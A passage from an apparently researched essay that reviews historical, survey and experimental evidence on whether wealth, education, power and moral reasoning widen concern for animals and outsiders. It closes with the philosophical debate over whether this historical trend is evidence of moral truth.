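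*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) reproduced this pattern with real food and real money. Participants could buy a cheap cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted on whether to ban the cheap cookie for their group. In the control condition, about 80 percent of those who had chosen snacks made with caged eggs voted to ban them. This ruled out the explanation that the voters and the shoppers were different people.

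Ignorance explained only part of the gap. Even when participants had clear information about the eggs, the share who voted for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share of purchased snacks made with cage-free eggs. The researchers also tested whether people vote generously because one vote rarely changes the result. If so, the gap should have been larger in groups of about 50 than in groups of about five, but it was larger in the small groups. This suggests that many people sincerely wanted the ban, although only a cookie was at stake.

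Lusk's *Why don't we vote like we shop?* reports that after a ban, between 22 and 43 percent of people who had bought a cookie bought nothing. So people may accept a rule that makes everyone pay more and still avoid paying more themselves. Lusk suggests that people may be more public-spirited when they vote than when they shop. If so, they care more about animals than their purchases indicate, though they will give up less than their votes imply.

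The gap can narrow, as it has for eggs in Britain. The law requires shell eggs to carry labels showing how farmers keep the hens, many supermarkets have stopped selling caged eggs, and most shoppers now pay extra for free-range. But only a few percent of British meat chickens are free-range or organic, and the price premium for those is much larger. This fits the earlier illustration of people with a small, fixed concern for animals, who start paying to protect them only when the price is low enough.

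### Protection in poorer societies

Some societies tried to protect animals long before anyone was rich by modern standards. Ashoka, who ruled most of India in the third century BC, had his policies carved on rocks and pillars. In one edict, he says that his kitchens used to kill many thousands of animals a day but now kill only two peacocks and sometimes a deer, and he promises to spare even these. Another edict protected a long list of animals, including parrots, bats and tortoises, and banned killing animals under six months old. It also limited fishing and castration on certain days.

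Ashoka appointed officials to promote his moral code, but no independent records show how well they enforced the rules on animals. He himself wrote that persuasion had achieved more than regulation. A Greek inscription at Kandahar, in present-day Afghanistan, claims that the king's hunters and fishermen had given up their work, but this was his government's own account.

The Jains' protections have lasted much longer, and their communities have paid for animal shelters for centuries. In the twelfth century Kumarapala, a king in western India influenced by a Jain monk, banned the slaughter of animals. A later Jain chronicle says that he confiscated a merchant's property for killing a louse and spent it on a temple, though the story may be a legend. Kumarapala's successors did not keep the ban.

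Jain communities have enforced their own rules much more reliably. A 2019-2020 Pew Research Center survey found that 92 percent of Indian Jains were vegetarian, compared with 39 percent of all Indian adults. Jains are now one of India's richest religious groups, but their rules are far older than that wealth.

In 675 the Japanese emperor Tenmu banned eating cattle, horses, dogs, monkeys and chickens from the fourth month to the ninth. Buddhism influenced the ban, but those months were also the farming season, so he may have wanted to protect working animals. Later rulers issued similar bans, which suggests that people often ignored them. Hunters went on eating deer and wild boar, which Tenmu had not banned.

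The shogun Tokugawa Tsunayoshi went much further between the 1680s and his death in 1709. His Laws of Compassion protected many animals, especially dogs, as well as abandoned children. Officials exiled or executed some offenders and taxed townspeople to feed tens of thousands of dogs in kennels, though hostile chroniclers probably exaggerated the harshness. His successor repealed most of the rules on animals almost immediately. In 1872 Emperor Meiji publicly ate beef as part of Japan's effort to modernise, and the Japanese now eat far more meat than their poorer ancestors did.

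These rules, like the early Jain scriptures, suggest that people can care about animals without being rich. But many of the bans depended on one ruler, and the Jains' success suggests that a community's everyday customs can protect animals better than a ruler's decree.

### Whether cheap substitutes will help

Optimists can reply that people already care about animals and lack only a convenient way to act on that concern. Our World in Data makes a version of this argument, suggesting that more people may switch to meat made from plants or grown from animal cells when it costs no more than ordinary meat. In the earlier illustration, this would lower the price of protection. Wealth and knowledge would then have helped animals by making the research possible.

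Sales of alternatives to farmed meat have been disappointing so far. Revenue at Beyond Meat, one of the best-known makers of plant-based meat, fell from about $465 million in 2021 to less than $300 million in 2025, and Americans bought less plant-based meat over the same period. Cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, reached American restaurants in 2023, and a British company began selling pet food made with it in 2025. But the industry is still tiny, and in April 2026 Our World in Data still described cultivated meat as something people would be able to buy "soon".

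This doesn't refute the optimists, because most substitutes still cost more than the meat they imitate, and many people think they taste worse. In 2020, the economists Ellen Van Loo, Vincenzina Caputo and Jayson Lusk used a survey with hypothetical choices of burgers to study what Americans would buy at equal prices. Among those who chose a burger, 72 percent picked beef from cattle, 23 percent picked one of two plant-based burgers and 5 percent picked cultivated meat. So equal prices might greatly increase sales of substitutes while leaving most people eating meat from slaughtered animals. Tastes could change as the products improve, but many people would need more than a lower price to switch.

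Producers can also use their political power to keep substitutes off the market. By the end of 2025, seven American states had banned the sale of cultivated meat, at least temporarily, often with support from cattle farmers. Animals can't lobby against such laws, so the outcome depends on consumers, advocates and the companies that hope to profit from substitutes.

If substitutes become cheaper and better, they could spare billions of animals without anyone caring more about them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors, trucks and cars had replaced most of them. The change ended most of the overwork and beatings that had troubled early campaigners against cruelty. People bought the machines because they were cheaper and more useful than horses, and sent many of the unneeded horses to slaughter.

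## What surveys and experiments find about rich, educated and powerful people

History shows how societies treated weaker beings, but rarely whether the people who treated them best were richer, better educated or more powerful than their neighbours. Surveys and experiments can compare individuals directly, but most record what people say, or what they do when little is at stake.

### The size of people's moral circles

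The psychologist Charlie Crimston and colleagues published the Moral Expansiveness Scale in 2016 to measure the size of a person's moral circle. Respondents place 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, villains, chimpanzees, fish and trees, in a set of concentric circles. Each entity scores 3 in the inner circle, 2 in the outer circle, 1 at the fringes and 0 outside, so totals run from 0 to 90.

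Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, gave the scale to 6,665 people recruited through universities in 36 countries. The average score was 46, and only about 4 percent of the variation was between countries. National income did not predict scores (*b* = −0.56, *p* = .52), nor did democracy or the homicide rate. Within countries, people who trusted others more scored slightly higher. According to the article's discussion, this also held between countries, but the results show no clear link at that level. People who placed themselves higher on the social ladder scored about the same as everyone else.

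The samples limit what we can conclude about national wealth. The average participant was under 22. A university student in Uganda is probably much better off and better educated than most Ugandans, while a Dutch student is closer to the Dutch average, so comparing students may hide real differences between populations. Kirkland and colleagues also put income, democracy and a general index of prosperity into the same statistical model. These tend to rise together, so the effect of any one is hard to detect.

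A total score also doesn't show which entities a person cares about. Someone who puts 15 entities at the centre and excludes the other 15 scores 45, the same as someone who puts 15 in the outer circle and 15 at the fringes and excludes none. Respondents can also place a fish near the centre without giving anything up.

### Dividing $1,000 between two people

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, avoided the problem with students by adding questions to the 2020 Gallup World Poll, which surveyed representative samples totalling about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Respondents divided a hypothetical $1,000, converted into local currency and scaled to local incomes, between two people with the same standard of living. They could keep none of it. In some questions, one person was a relative, a friend, a neighbour or someone who shared the respondent's religion or ethnicity, and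 the other was a random stranger from the same country. Another question paired a compatriot with someone from anywhere in the world.

A respondent's universalism is the average percentage that went to the more distant person, so 50 means an equal split. The average was 37. Suppose that a respondent gives weight *α* to the closer person's welfare and *β* to the stranger's, and that each extra dollar matters less than the one before (Cappelen and colleagues use logarithms). The best share for the stranger is then

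*β* / (*α* + *β*)

A share of 37 percent means giving the closer person about 1.7 times as much weight as the stranger. Multiplying both weights by ten would leave the share unchanged, so the task measures how evenly people spread their concern. Someone who cares very little about anybody can still score an even 50 percent. The task also covers only humans.

Within countries, people in the top 40 percent of incomes were slightly less universalist than others. The difference was smaller than the 2.1-point gap between men and women, but it appeared in both rich and poor countries. University graduates were more universalist than non-graduates in rich Western countries. In other rich countries, such as Japan and South Korea, the two groups did not clearly differ. In low- and middle-income countries, graduates were less universalist. If education itself widened concern, we would expect a more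 consistent pattern. Western universities may teach something distinctive, or attract people who already think this way.

Average universalism ranged from about 26 in China, India and Israel to 46 in Ethiopia. Richer countries were, if anything, slightly less universalist (*r* = −0.24, *p* = .07). The difference came entirely from choices between people in the same country (*r* = −0.43); national income was unrelated to how people treated foreigners (*r* = −0.01). This fits poorly with the theory that security widens concern, though people can tolerate strangers, as residents of rich countries tend to say they do, and still favour their friends and relatives.

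Democracy predicted universalism better than income did, with a correlation of 0.22, or 0.42 after controlling for income. To look for a causal effect, Cappelen and colleagues compared age groups, because young people have spent more of their lives under democracy than old people in some countries and less in others. Each extra point of average lifetime democracy, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with 0.38 more points of universalism. National income over a person's lifetime had no clear effect. Migrants from more democratic countries also divided money more evenly between insiders and strangers than other migrants in the same place, but they treated foreigners no better.

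Respondents gave more to the stranger in 11 percent of decisions, and many of these respondents or their interviewers seem to have swapped the two amounts. Cappelen and colleagues therefore reversed the answers of about 7 percent of respondents. Most of their results hold without this correction, but the one on lifetime democracy is no longer statistically significant.

### Whether richer people behave worse

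In the early 2010s, psychologists at Berkeley reported that people of higher social class cared less about others. In *Having less, giving more* (2010), Paul Piff and colleagues found lower-class people more generous, trusting and helpful, and attributed this partly to greater compassion. *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) reported seven more studies. Drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians at junctions near San Francisco. Students led to feel that they ranked high in society took about twice as many sweets from a jar meant for children. In a role-playing exercise, higher-class participants were more willing to hide from a job applicant that the job would soon disappear. *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed* recounts that in the last study, people prompted to think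 about the benefits of greed were about equally inclined to behave unethically whatever their class.

These studies were small. Even if the effects were real, seven studies of that size would all succeed only about 2 percent of the time, according to a calculation by the psychologist Gregory Francis cited in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015). This suggests that researchers published selectively or analysed the data flexibly.

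Korndörfer and colleagues instead used large surveys from Germany, the United States and other countries. In most of their eight studies, higher-class people were more likely to give to charity, volunteer and help others, and they gave a larger percentage of their income. Earlier research had often found that the poor gave the largest percentage, but much of it left out households that gave nothing. Among donors in one American survey, the poorest gave 4.3 percent of their income and the richest 2.1 percent. Poor households are more likely to give nothing, so including non-donors can reverse the pattern. Forethought's less flattering figures for the rich measure giving as a share of wealth rather than income, so they could also be right.

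Surveys rely on people to report their own good deeds. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, avoided this by delivering letters to the wrong houses in a Dutch city. They chose 180 rich households, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 poor ones, with about €27,000. Each envelope was partly see-through and held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson, with either cash or a bank card that only the grandson could use.

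| Contents | Rich households that returned it | Poor households that returned it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 77% | 28% |
| Bank card | 86% | 48% |

Need explains part of the gap. Poor households returned fewer letters the longer it had been since payday, while rich households showed no such decline. After accounting for this and the distance to the nearest mailbox, Andreoni and colleagues still found that rich households were 31 percentage points more likely to return a letter with a bank card. The grandfather and grandson could not know who had the letter, so they could not reward or punish anyone. But returning it took only about three minutes, and the experiment covered one kind of favour in one city. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour*, a study of lost letters in city suburbs, found that return rates depended on residents' education and occupations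 but not consistently on their economic resources.

Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025), in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, retested 35 claims from this field on 33,536 people. In the job negotiation, higher-class people were slightly less likely to lie in the United States, France and India, the reverse of Piff's result, and class made no clear difference in Switzerland. Lower-class people reported more compassion only in the United States, where the difference was tiny. But higher-class people had a stronger sense of entitlement in three of the four countries, and in all four they were more biased against people with little education.

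In the largest summary of the evidence, *Social class and prosociality* (2025), Junhui Wu and colleagues combined 471 studies of 2.3 million people and found that higher-class people were slightly more helpful and generous (*r* = .065). If we split people into halves by class and by generosity, a correlation of this size would put about 53 percent of the higher-class half in the more generous half, compared with 47 percent of the lower-class half. NDTV's *Can Money Buy Morality?* (2025) describes a separate study of 80,000 people in 76 countries that also found a modest positive link with income.

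Class correlated more strongly with costly help (*r* = .079) than with the intention to help (*r* = .039). Wu (2025), in *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial*, interprets this as mainly a difference in people's ability to help. This fits the earlier illustration, in which wealth lets an agent act on a concern it already had. The link between class and helping was also stronger in public (*r* = .065) than in private (*r* = .016), which suggests richer people may help partly to protect their reputations. But only a few studies made that comparison, and nobody was watching the Dutch households that returned the letters.

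### Power over other people

Class is an imperfect guide to power, because a wealthy retired person may control nobody while a badly paid prison guard controls many people. In *Power, Distress, and Compassion* (2008), Gerben van Kleef and colleagues asked pairs of students to tell each other about times when they had suffered greatly. Listeners who generally felt more powerful reported less distress and less compassion. The study didn't change how powerful anyone felt, so less compassionate people may just be more likely to feel powerful.

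To vary how powerful students felt, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked them to write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006). The students then drew a letter E on their own foreheads. A third of those who remembered having power drew it so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 percent of the others. Only 57 people took part, and when Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated the experiment at 20 universities for *Many Labs 3* (2016), they found almost no effect.

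The effect of power may depend on what people already want. Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001) seated some students in a professor's chair and others in the visitor's chair, then let them divide tasks between themselves and another person. Students in the professor's chair took on more of the work if they tended to put others' needs first, and left more of it for the other person if they tended to keep track of favours. But the samples were small, and similar experiments have often failed to replicate.

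Giving people real control over others' money is a better test. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders decide how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could pay themselves more by reducing the group's total earnings, and their followers could not stop them. In an experiment with 478 participants, leaders did this more when they had more followers and more options. In a second experiment, with 240 people, honest leaders behaved better at first, but power still affected them. Some of that effect may be temptation, because more options gave leaders more ways to profit, but people with power outside the laboratory face the same temptation.

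### Whether moral knowledge changes what people eat

Ethics professors know the moral arguments about animals better than almost anyone. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked nearly 600 professors in five American states what they thought of eating mammals and what they had eaten at their last evening meal.

| Professors | Called regularly eating mammals morally bad | Ate mammal meat at last evening meal |
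|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other subjects | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors of other subjects to condemn eating mammals, but the differences in what they ate were small enough to be due to chance. The professors reported their own meals, and a single dinner is a crude measure of diet. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019. They also found that ethicists generally behaved no better than other academics. Vegetarianism was an exception, since ethicists condemned eating meat more strongly and reported eating less of it.

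Ethicists may have chosen their subject because of views they already held, so an experiment on students is better evidence about the effect of learning the arguments. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 Californian students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charity. Each group read an article and discussed it for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group.

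The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52 percent in the other group. In a later study, the same researchers found a similar fall, from 51 to 42 percent, but they did not assign the comparison group at random. Students may have compensated by eating more meat off campus, and the receipts don't show whether the change lasted for years. Still, a single lesson apparently led students to drop about one in seven of their larger meat purchases for the sake of animals that could do nothing for them. This supports Singer's view that argument can widen concern, at least when the sacrifice is small.

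### Intelligence, prejudice and vegetarianism

People who score higher on tests of cognitive ability tend to express less prejudice. Emma Onraet and colleagues (2015) combined 23 studies of about 27,000 people and found a correlation of −0.19. But Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford (2016) argue that the result depends on which groups researchers ask about. In a survey of 5,914 Americans, people with higher scores were warmer towards some groups, such as ethnic minorities and gay people, but colder towards others, such as Christian fundamentalists and big business. Overall, they were about as prejudiced as people with lower scores. Because big business is powerful, though, the findings are compatible with the idea that intelligence makes people somewhat kinder to weaker groups.

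In *Are Smart People Less Racist?* (2016), the sociologist Geoffrey Wodtke analysed surveys of more than 20,000 white Americans. Those with better verbal skills were less likely to express prejudice against Black people and more likely to support racial integration in principle, but no more likely to support a range of policies meant to reduce racial inequality. Some may have thought the policies wouldn't work. The pattern also fits the worry that cleverer people are mainly better at learning which opinions are respectable.

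Catharine Gale and colleagues (2007) followed 8,170 British people who had taken an IQ test at the age of ten. Of these, 366 called themselves vegetarian by the age of 30, although a third of that group ate fish or chicken. Each additional 15 points in childhood IQ was associated with 38 percent higher odds of being vegetarian, or 20 percent after the researchers accounted for sex, social class and qualifications. For someone with the average 4.5 percent chance of being vegetarian, 38 percent higher odds would mean a chance of only about 6 percent. Intelligence may have helped some people see a moral problem with meat, but the great majority of the highest-scoring children still ate it as adults.

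### Children's moral circles

*When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that some children's moral circles shrink as they grow older. Children's reasoning improves with age, so we might expect the opposite if reasoning widens concern. In one study, American children aged five to nine tended to save two dogs or ten pigs over one person, while adults tended to save one person over 100 of either animal. In another study, young American and German children thought that even strangers had to help a child in need, while older children thought that only the child's parents did.

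Culture seems to affect how this view changes with age. Older children in India and Japan generally still thought that friends and strangers had to help, and older children in Uganda thought so more often than younger ones did. Adults may teach small children that everyone should help everyone, then teach older ones the exceptions. Young children may also not understand how much a helper gives up.

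This evidence concerns what children say people ought to do. Other studies find that as children get older, they become more willing to give stickers to strangers and to give up their own resources to correct an unfair division. So as children grow up, they may become more willing to make sacrifices to help others while also learning to exclude more beings from moral concern. Marshall and colleagues don't test whether reasoning narrows concern, but the findings about animals count against the idea that people start out caring about only a few beings and come to care about more through reasoning.

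### How a society can change when its richest members don't

Growth could make a society kinder without making its richest members more generous, and Robin Hanson likewise suggests that national and individual wealth act differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's concern for weaker beings is

20 + 0.5*M* − 0.1(*Y* − *M*)

where *Y* is the person's own income and *M* is the national average.

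| National average (*M*) | Own income (*Y*) | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 15 | 24.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 47.5 |
| 50 | 75 | 42.5 |

In both countries the richer person cares less than the poorer one, but everyone in the rich country cares more than anyone in the poor country. A person who gets a raise that others don't get becomes slightly less caring, while growth that raises everyone's income makes everyone more caring. This could happen if national wealth makes everyone more caring through schools and laws, while ruthless people are more likely to become richer than their neighbours.

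Growth can also change a society without changing any individual's values, as when industrialisation gave more political power to Britons who already opposed slavery. Differences between individuals can disappear once a reform succeeds. Education may have predicted opposition to slavery in 1780, but it can hardly do so now that almost everyone opposes it.

These mechanisms make the historical trend compatible with flat or negative results within countries. They don't explain the comparisons between countries. The invented example predicts more concern in richer countries, but neither the students' moral circles nor the division of $1,000 showed it. This may be because people in poor countries today have grown up with ideas about human rights that nobody had when Britain was equally poor. Countries also differ in ways that have little to do with wealth. Cappelen and colleagues found less universalism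 where people had historically relied on large extended families or shared irrigation systems. Researchers would need to ask the same questions in the same countries over several decades to separate these influences from the effect of growth, but the Moral Expansiveness Scale has existed only since 2016.

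## Whether the historical trend is evidence of moral truth

Rich, educated and powerful people are not reliably kinder than others, but that doesn't explain why whole societies turned against slavery or torture. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks people gradually discovered moral facts. This is a form of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If he is right, the moral circle has grown much as mathematics has, and a mind that reasons better than humans might make the same discoveries and more. If values changed only because people grew richer or the oppressed fought back, there might be no moral facts for a better reasoner to discover.

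### Huemer's argument

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics*, uses an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the facts. He wants to explain a trend toward what he calls liberalism, a broad outlook that treats persons as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. He says attitudes in almost every country have moved in this direction over the centuries on war, murder, torture, execution, slavery, race, women's rights, democracy and empire. All his examples concern people, many of whom could fight, strike or vote.

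Huemer argues that genes can't explain the trend. If liberal values had helped our ancestors to reproduce, they should have spread long before recorded history. If they began to help only recently, evolution has had too little time to spread them. American segregation laws ended in the 1960s, and there is no sign that racists had begun to have fewer children. He also considers a gene that makes people liberal when they are safe and well off, but he sees no reason why evolution would favour it, and he points out that rich, secure aristocrats oppressed everyone else. Buchanan and Powell's theory that hostility to outsiders is a conditional trait offers a reason, but it has more trouble explaining the aristocrats, unless fear of revolt made them less secure than they looked.

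Culture can change much faster than genes, but Huemer thinks that a cultural explanation of the trend still leaves unexplained why so many cultures changed in the same way. For example, Lincoln freed slaves partly to help win a war, but that doesn't explain why every other country also banned slavery. If slavery, torture and the exclusion of women from voting each ended for its own local reasons, it would be a remarkable coincidence that all the changes fit one outlook.

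Huemer's own explanation starts from the claim that humans can know some things by reason alone, including mathematics and some of ethics. Emotions, desires and upbringing distort moral beliefs, so early societies get morality badly wrong, much as they get medicine and astronomy wrong. In each generation, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest, though even they rarely move far from the views of their own culture. John Locke, for example, argued in 1689 for tolerating other religions, but not atheists. Once people had accepted religious tolerance, later reformers could ask for tolerance of atheists too. Huemer expects reformers to be persuasive because they are more rational than their opponents and tend to have more influential jobs.

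Huemer accepts that moral facts may have no physical effects. He therefore explains the end of slavery like this:

1. Human moral beliefs tend to grow more accurate.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people would probably come to think it seriously unjust.
4. Humans tend to abolish what most of them consider seriously unjust.
5. So humans would probably abolish slavery.

### What rational learning would look like

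Robin Hanson argues in *Testing Moral Progress* that if people were learning moral truths, their views should have changed fastest when they were getting the most new evidence or doing the most thinking. Most of the change came in the last two centuries, so Huemer needs a reason to think that people learned much more in that period. He can fairly answer that far more people could read, publish and argue by then, and that each reform made the next one easier to imagine.

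Hanson also argues that rational people learn from one another, so moral discoveries should spread worldwide. Learning might then explain the world's average opinion, but not why countries still differ so much. But people also disagree about questions that scientists settled long ago. Huemer cites a 2012 Gallup poll in which 46 percent of Americans held a creationist view of human origins. Persistent disagreement therefore doesn't prove that there are no moral truths to discover, though it does suggest that something other than evidence strongly influences what people believe.

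Another of Hanson's objections comes from probability theory. The beliefs of a rational learner should follow a random walk, so she can't predict whether her next piece of evidence will, on average, raise or lower her confidence. Suppose she is 60 percent confident that a practice is wrong and is about to examine a new argument against it. The argument has an 80 percent chance of seeming sound to her if the practice is wrong and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. By the rules of probability, her confidence should rise to 80 percent if the argument seems sound and fall to 30 percent if it doesn't.

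| What she assumes | Chance that the argument seems sound | Her average confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The practice is wrong | 80% | 70% |
| The practice is not wrong | 30% | 45% |
| She doesn't know which | 60% | 60% |

Someone who is 60 percent confident in a claim doesn't know whether her confidence will rise or fall, so she should expect it to stay at 60 percent on average. If she could foresee a rise, she would already have a reason to be more confident. But attitudes to slavery, torture and women's rights moved in one direction for generations.

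Huemer can reply using the first row of the table. If the practice is wrong, her confidence will rise to 70 percent on average, and further arguments will tend to push it higher. We would therefore expect a steady trend if people were slowly learning something true, even though they couldn't have predicted the trend themselves. Huemer also thinks people begin with strong biases and lose them slowly, so he doesn't claim that they are ideal reasoners.

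His theory is therefore compatible with a steady trend, but so is any theory in which something other than evidence changes people's minds. If people who accept his theory now expect their grandchildren to condemn eating meat, and think this will be a discovery, they should already be fairly confident that eating meat is wrong.

Hanson thinks wealth explains the changes better. He says that national values differ mainly on two factors, one of which correlates strongly with average wealth, and that countries which suddenly grow richer also change their values unusually fast. He guesses that wealth removes the fear that once turned foragers into farmers, so rich societies drift back towards foragers' values. He also says that national and individual wealth can have different effects. For example, richer countries spend a larger share of their income on medicine, but richer people spend a smaller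 share.

But wealth could also help people discover moral truths, since it pays for schools, books and time to think. People in rich countries probably know more geology too, and that doesn't make geological findings a mere product of wealth. The correlation is therefore compatible with Huemer's theory, although it makes the theory less necessary to explain the trend. The correlation also mostly concerns personal freedom and tolerance, and national wealth did not predict the size of students' moral circles.

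### Other causes of the same trend

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, agrees that values have moved in a broadly liberal direction, though he thinks Huemer exaggerates how consistently. He argues that the movement is less of a coincidence than it looks because the changes influenced one another. Slavery was often a racist practice, so its opponents also had reason to attack racism. Women borrowed the language of rights from other movements, and the French revolutionaries followed the American example. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together in 1948, in response to a war they had all just experienced. Because of these links, the changes across issues and countries are not independent pieces of evidence.

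Industrial societies also faced similar problems, and Hopster expects similar problems to produce similar moral rules. He thinks reasoning helped too, but mainly by exposing inconsistencies. For example, someone who loves dogs and condemns dog fighting may struggle to explain why factory farming is acceptable. Since people can also become consistent by caring about fewer beings, Hopster cites historical experience and pressure from excluded groups to explain why moral concern expanded. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan, 2019) challenges an earlier argument, similar to Huemer's, by the philosopher Michael Smith, who took growing moral agreement as evidence of moral facts.

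Hopster then asks why arguments against slavery persuaded so few people for so long if those who made them had seen a moral truth. He thinks abolition had to wait until wage labour offered a workable alternative. This is a reasonable challenge, but the right conditions can help people recognise a truth without creating it. Some scientific truths had to wait as well. In the third century BC, the Greek astronomer Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun, and most astronomers accepted this only about 1,900 years later.

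Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, offers a more specific rival explanation. He thinks most people have always wanted to be free from bullying and violence, and that liberal values spread when people gained the power to insist on that freedom. On his account, our distant ancestors lived under dominant males, as chimpanzees do. Hunter-gatherers overthrew these males and enforced equality, at least among men. Farming then produced large, armed hierarchies that were much harder to resist. He therefore sees the modern trend as partly a return to an older way of life.

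Revolutions spread because other groups wanted the same benefits. In 1780 an enslaved woman called Bett, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the Massachusetts constitution, which declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. In France, Olympe de Gouges answered the revolutionaries' declaration of the rights of man with one for women, and the new government later executed her. Cofnas asks why men who had supposedly discovered human equality applied it only to themselves. Huemer could answer that they saw only part of the truth, as Locke did. The two accounts differ more clearly over who will demand the next reform. Huemer expects it to be unusually clear-sighted thinkers and Cofnas expects it to be the people left out, but the campaign against slavery included both.

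Self-interest can't explain why people have come to care more about animals, so Cofnas also appeals to empathy. He argues that as governments suppressed violence, people became more sensitive to it and found it easier to sympathise with others. He doesn't think empathy detects moral truth, because it evolved to make people help relatives and partners who might return the favour. His account also fits people's weak concern for foreigners. In a 2017 poll, 57 percent of likely American voters thought their government spent too much on foreign aid, and only 6 percent thought it spent too little.

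Cofnas argues that if values would have become more liberal whether or not moral realism is true, the trend is no evidence either way. He doesn't claim to have refuted realism. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone is 50 percent confident in realism and thinks the trend had an 80 percent chance of happening if realism is true and a 10 percent chance if it is false. Learning of the trend should raise their confidence to about 89 percent. If Cofnas persuades them to raise the 10 percent to 60 percent, their confidence should rise to only about 57 percent.

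### If morality is enlightened self-interest

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts that Cofnas defeats Huemer's argument for moral facts that are independent of what anyone wants. But he defends a view he calls enlightened self-interest realism, on which moral truths are truths about how people can best achieve their own aims in the long run. The spread of liberal values could then still be a discovery, because people found out that oppression tends to provoke revolt and that fair cooperation works better.

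Arvan describes several versions of this view. The philosopher David Gauthier argues that people who compete for scarce goods do best by accepting a fair bargain. Arvan himself emphasises that people don't know what their future selves will need, and that breaking rules against lying, theft or violence often ends in disaster for those who do it. He thinks prudent people should therefore balance their own interests fairly against those of others. Each theory predicts how values should change, so historians could test it.

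But this sort of moral truth would do little to protect beings that can't resist. Arvan admits that some kings, tyrants and slaveholders may benefit from oppression throughout their lives. An agent that has nothing to fear from weaker beings, and no sympathy for them, could understand enlightened self-interest perfectly and still have no reason to treat them well. Uncertainty about the future might give it some reason for caution, as the Melians told the Athenians, but a secure enough agent could ignore that uncertainty.

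### The contingentist argument

Leffler (2024), in *Contingency, sociality, and moral progress*, accepts that moral progress has happened but denies that Huemer can explain it. His target is non-naturalism, the view that moral facts exist independently of minds, cause nothing, and are open to discovery through rational intuition. He calls an influence on people's moral beliefs contingent if it doesn't reliably lead them to such facts. Examples include prejudice, fashion and loyalty to a group. His argument has five premises:

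1. Contingent influences shape our moral attitudes to a significant extent.
2. Either these influences have some relation to the non-natural moral facts, or they have none.
3. If they have none, they have almost certainly led us away from those facts.
4. If they have one, they tend to give us knowledge of the facts, but a good explanation of moral progress is unlikely to include this.
5. If we don't know the non-natural moral facts, non-naturalism is false.

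The first four premises imply that we don't know these facts, and the fifth then implies that non-naturalism is false.

To support the fourth premise, Leffler compares Huemer's theory with ordinary social science. If trade improves attitudes and so makes countries more peaceful, as one theory claims, there should be more peace where trade grows. Huemer's theory doesn't predict when a reformer will see a moral truth, or provide a way to distinguish a true intuition from a false one that feels the same.

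Huemer's main defence is that mathematical facts, like moral facts, don't cause anything, yet people know many of them. This shows that people can know facts that have no effects, but mathematicians can check one another's proofs and largely agree on what counts as a proof. People who disagree about morality have no equally good way to settle the matter. Leffler's fifth premise is easier to reject, since moral facts could exist without anyone knowing them, as he acknowledges. But unknown moral facts couldn't explain why humans became kinder.

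Leffler's argument does not rule out moral truths that depend more closely on human attitudes or on ordinary natural facts. But if moral truths depend on human attitudes, a mind with different attitudes might have no reason to reach the same conclusions.

### Whether national values are converging

Hanson objected in *Testing Moral Progress* that the record shows "change, not convergence". Values can move in the same direction without converging, because convergence means the differences between them shrink. If support for some right rises from 40 to 60 percent in one country and from 50 to 90 percent in another, both have become more liberal but the gap has tripled.

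Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested this for recent decades in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024). They measured how far national averages differed on 40 values, using World Values Survey data from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The differences grew on 27 of the values. The spread between countries increased by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61 percent on euthanasia. Hanson notes in a later post, *World Value Drift*, that the fastest-diverging items were mostly about individual freedom and obedience, which are central to Inglehart and Welzel's theory.

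Hong Kong and Canada both roughly doubled their income per person between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of people who thought it important to teach children obedience fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia, but rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

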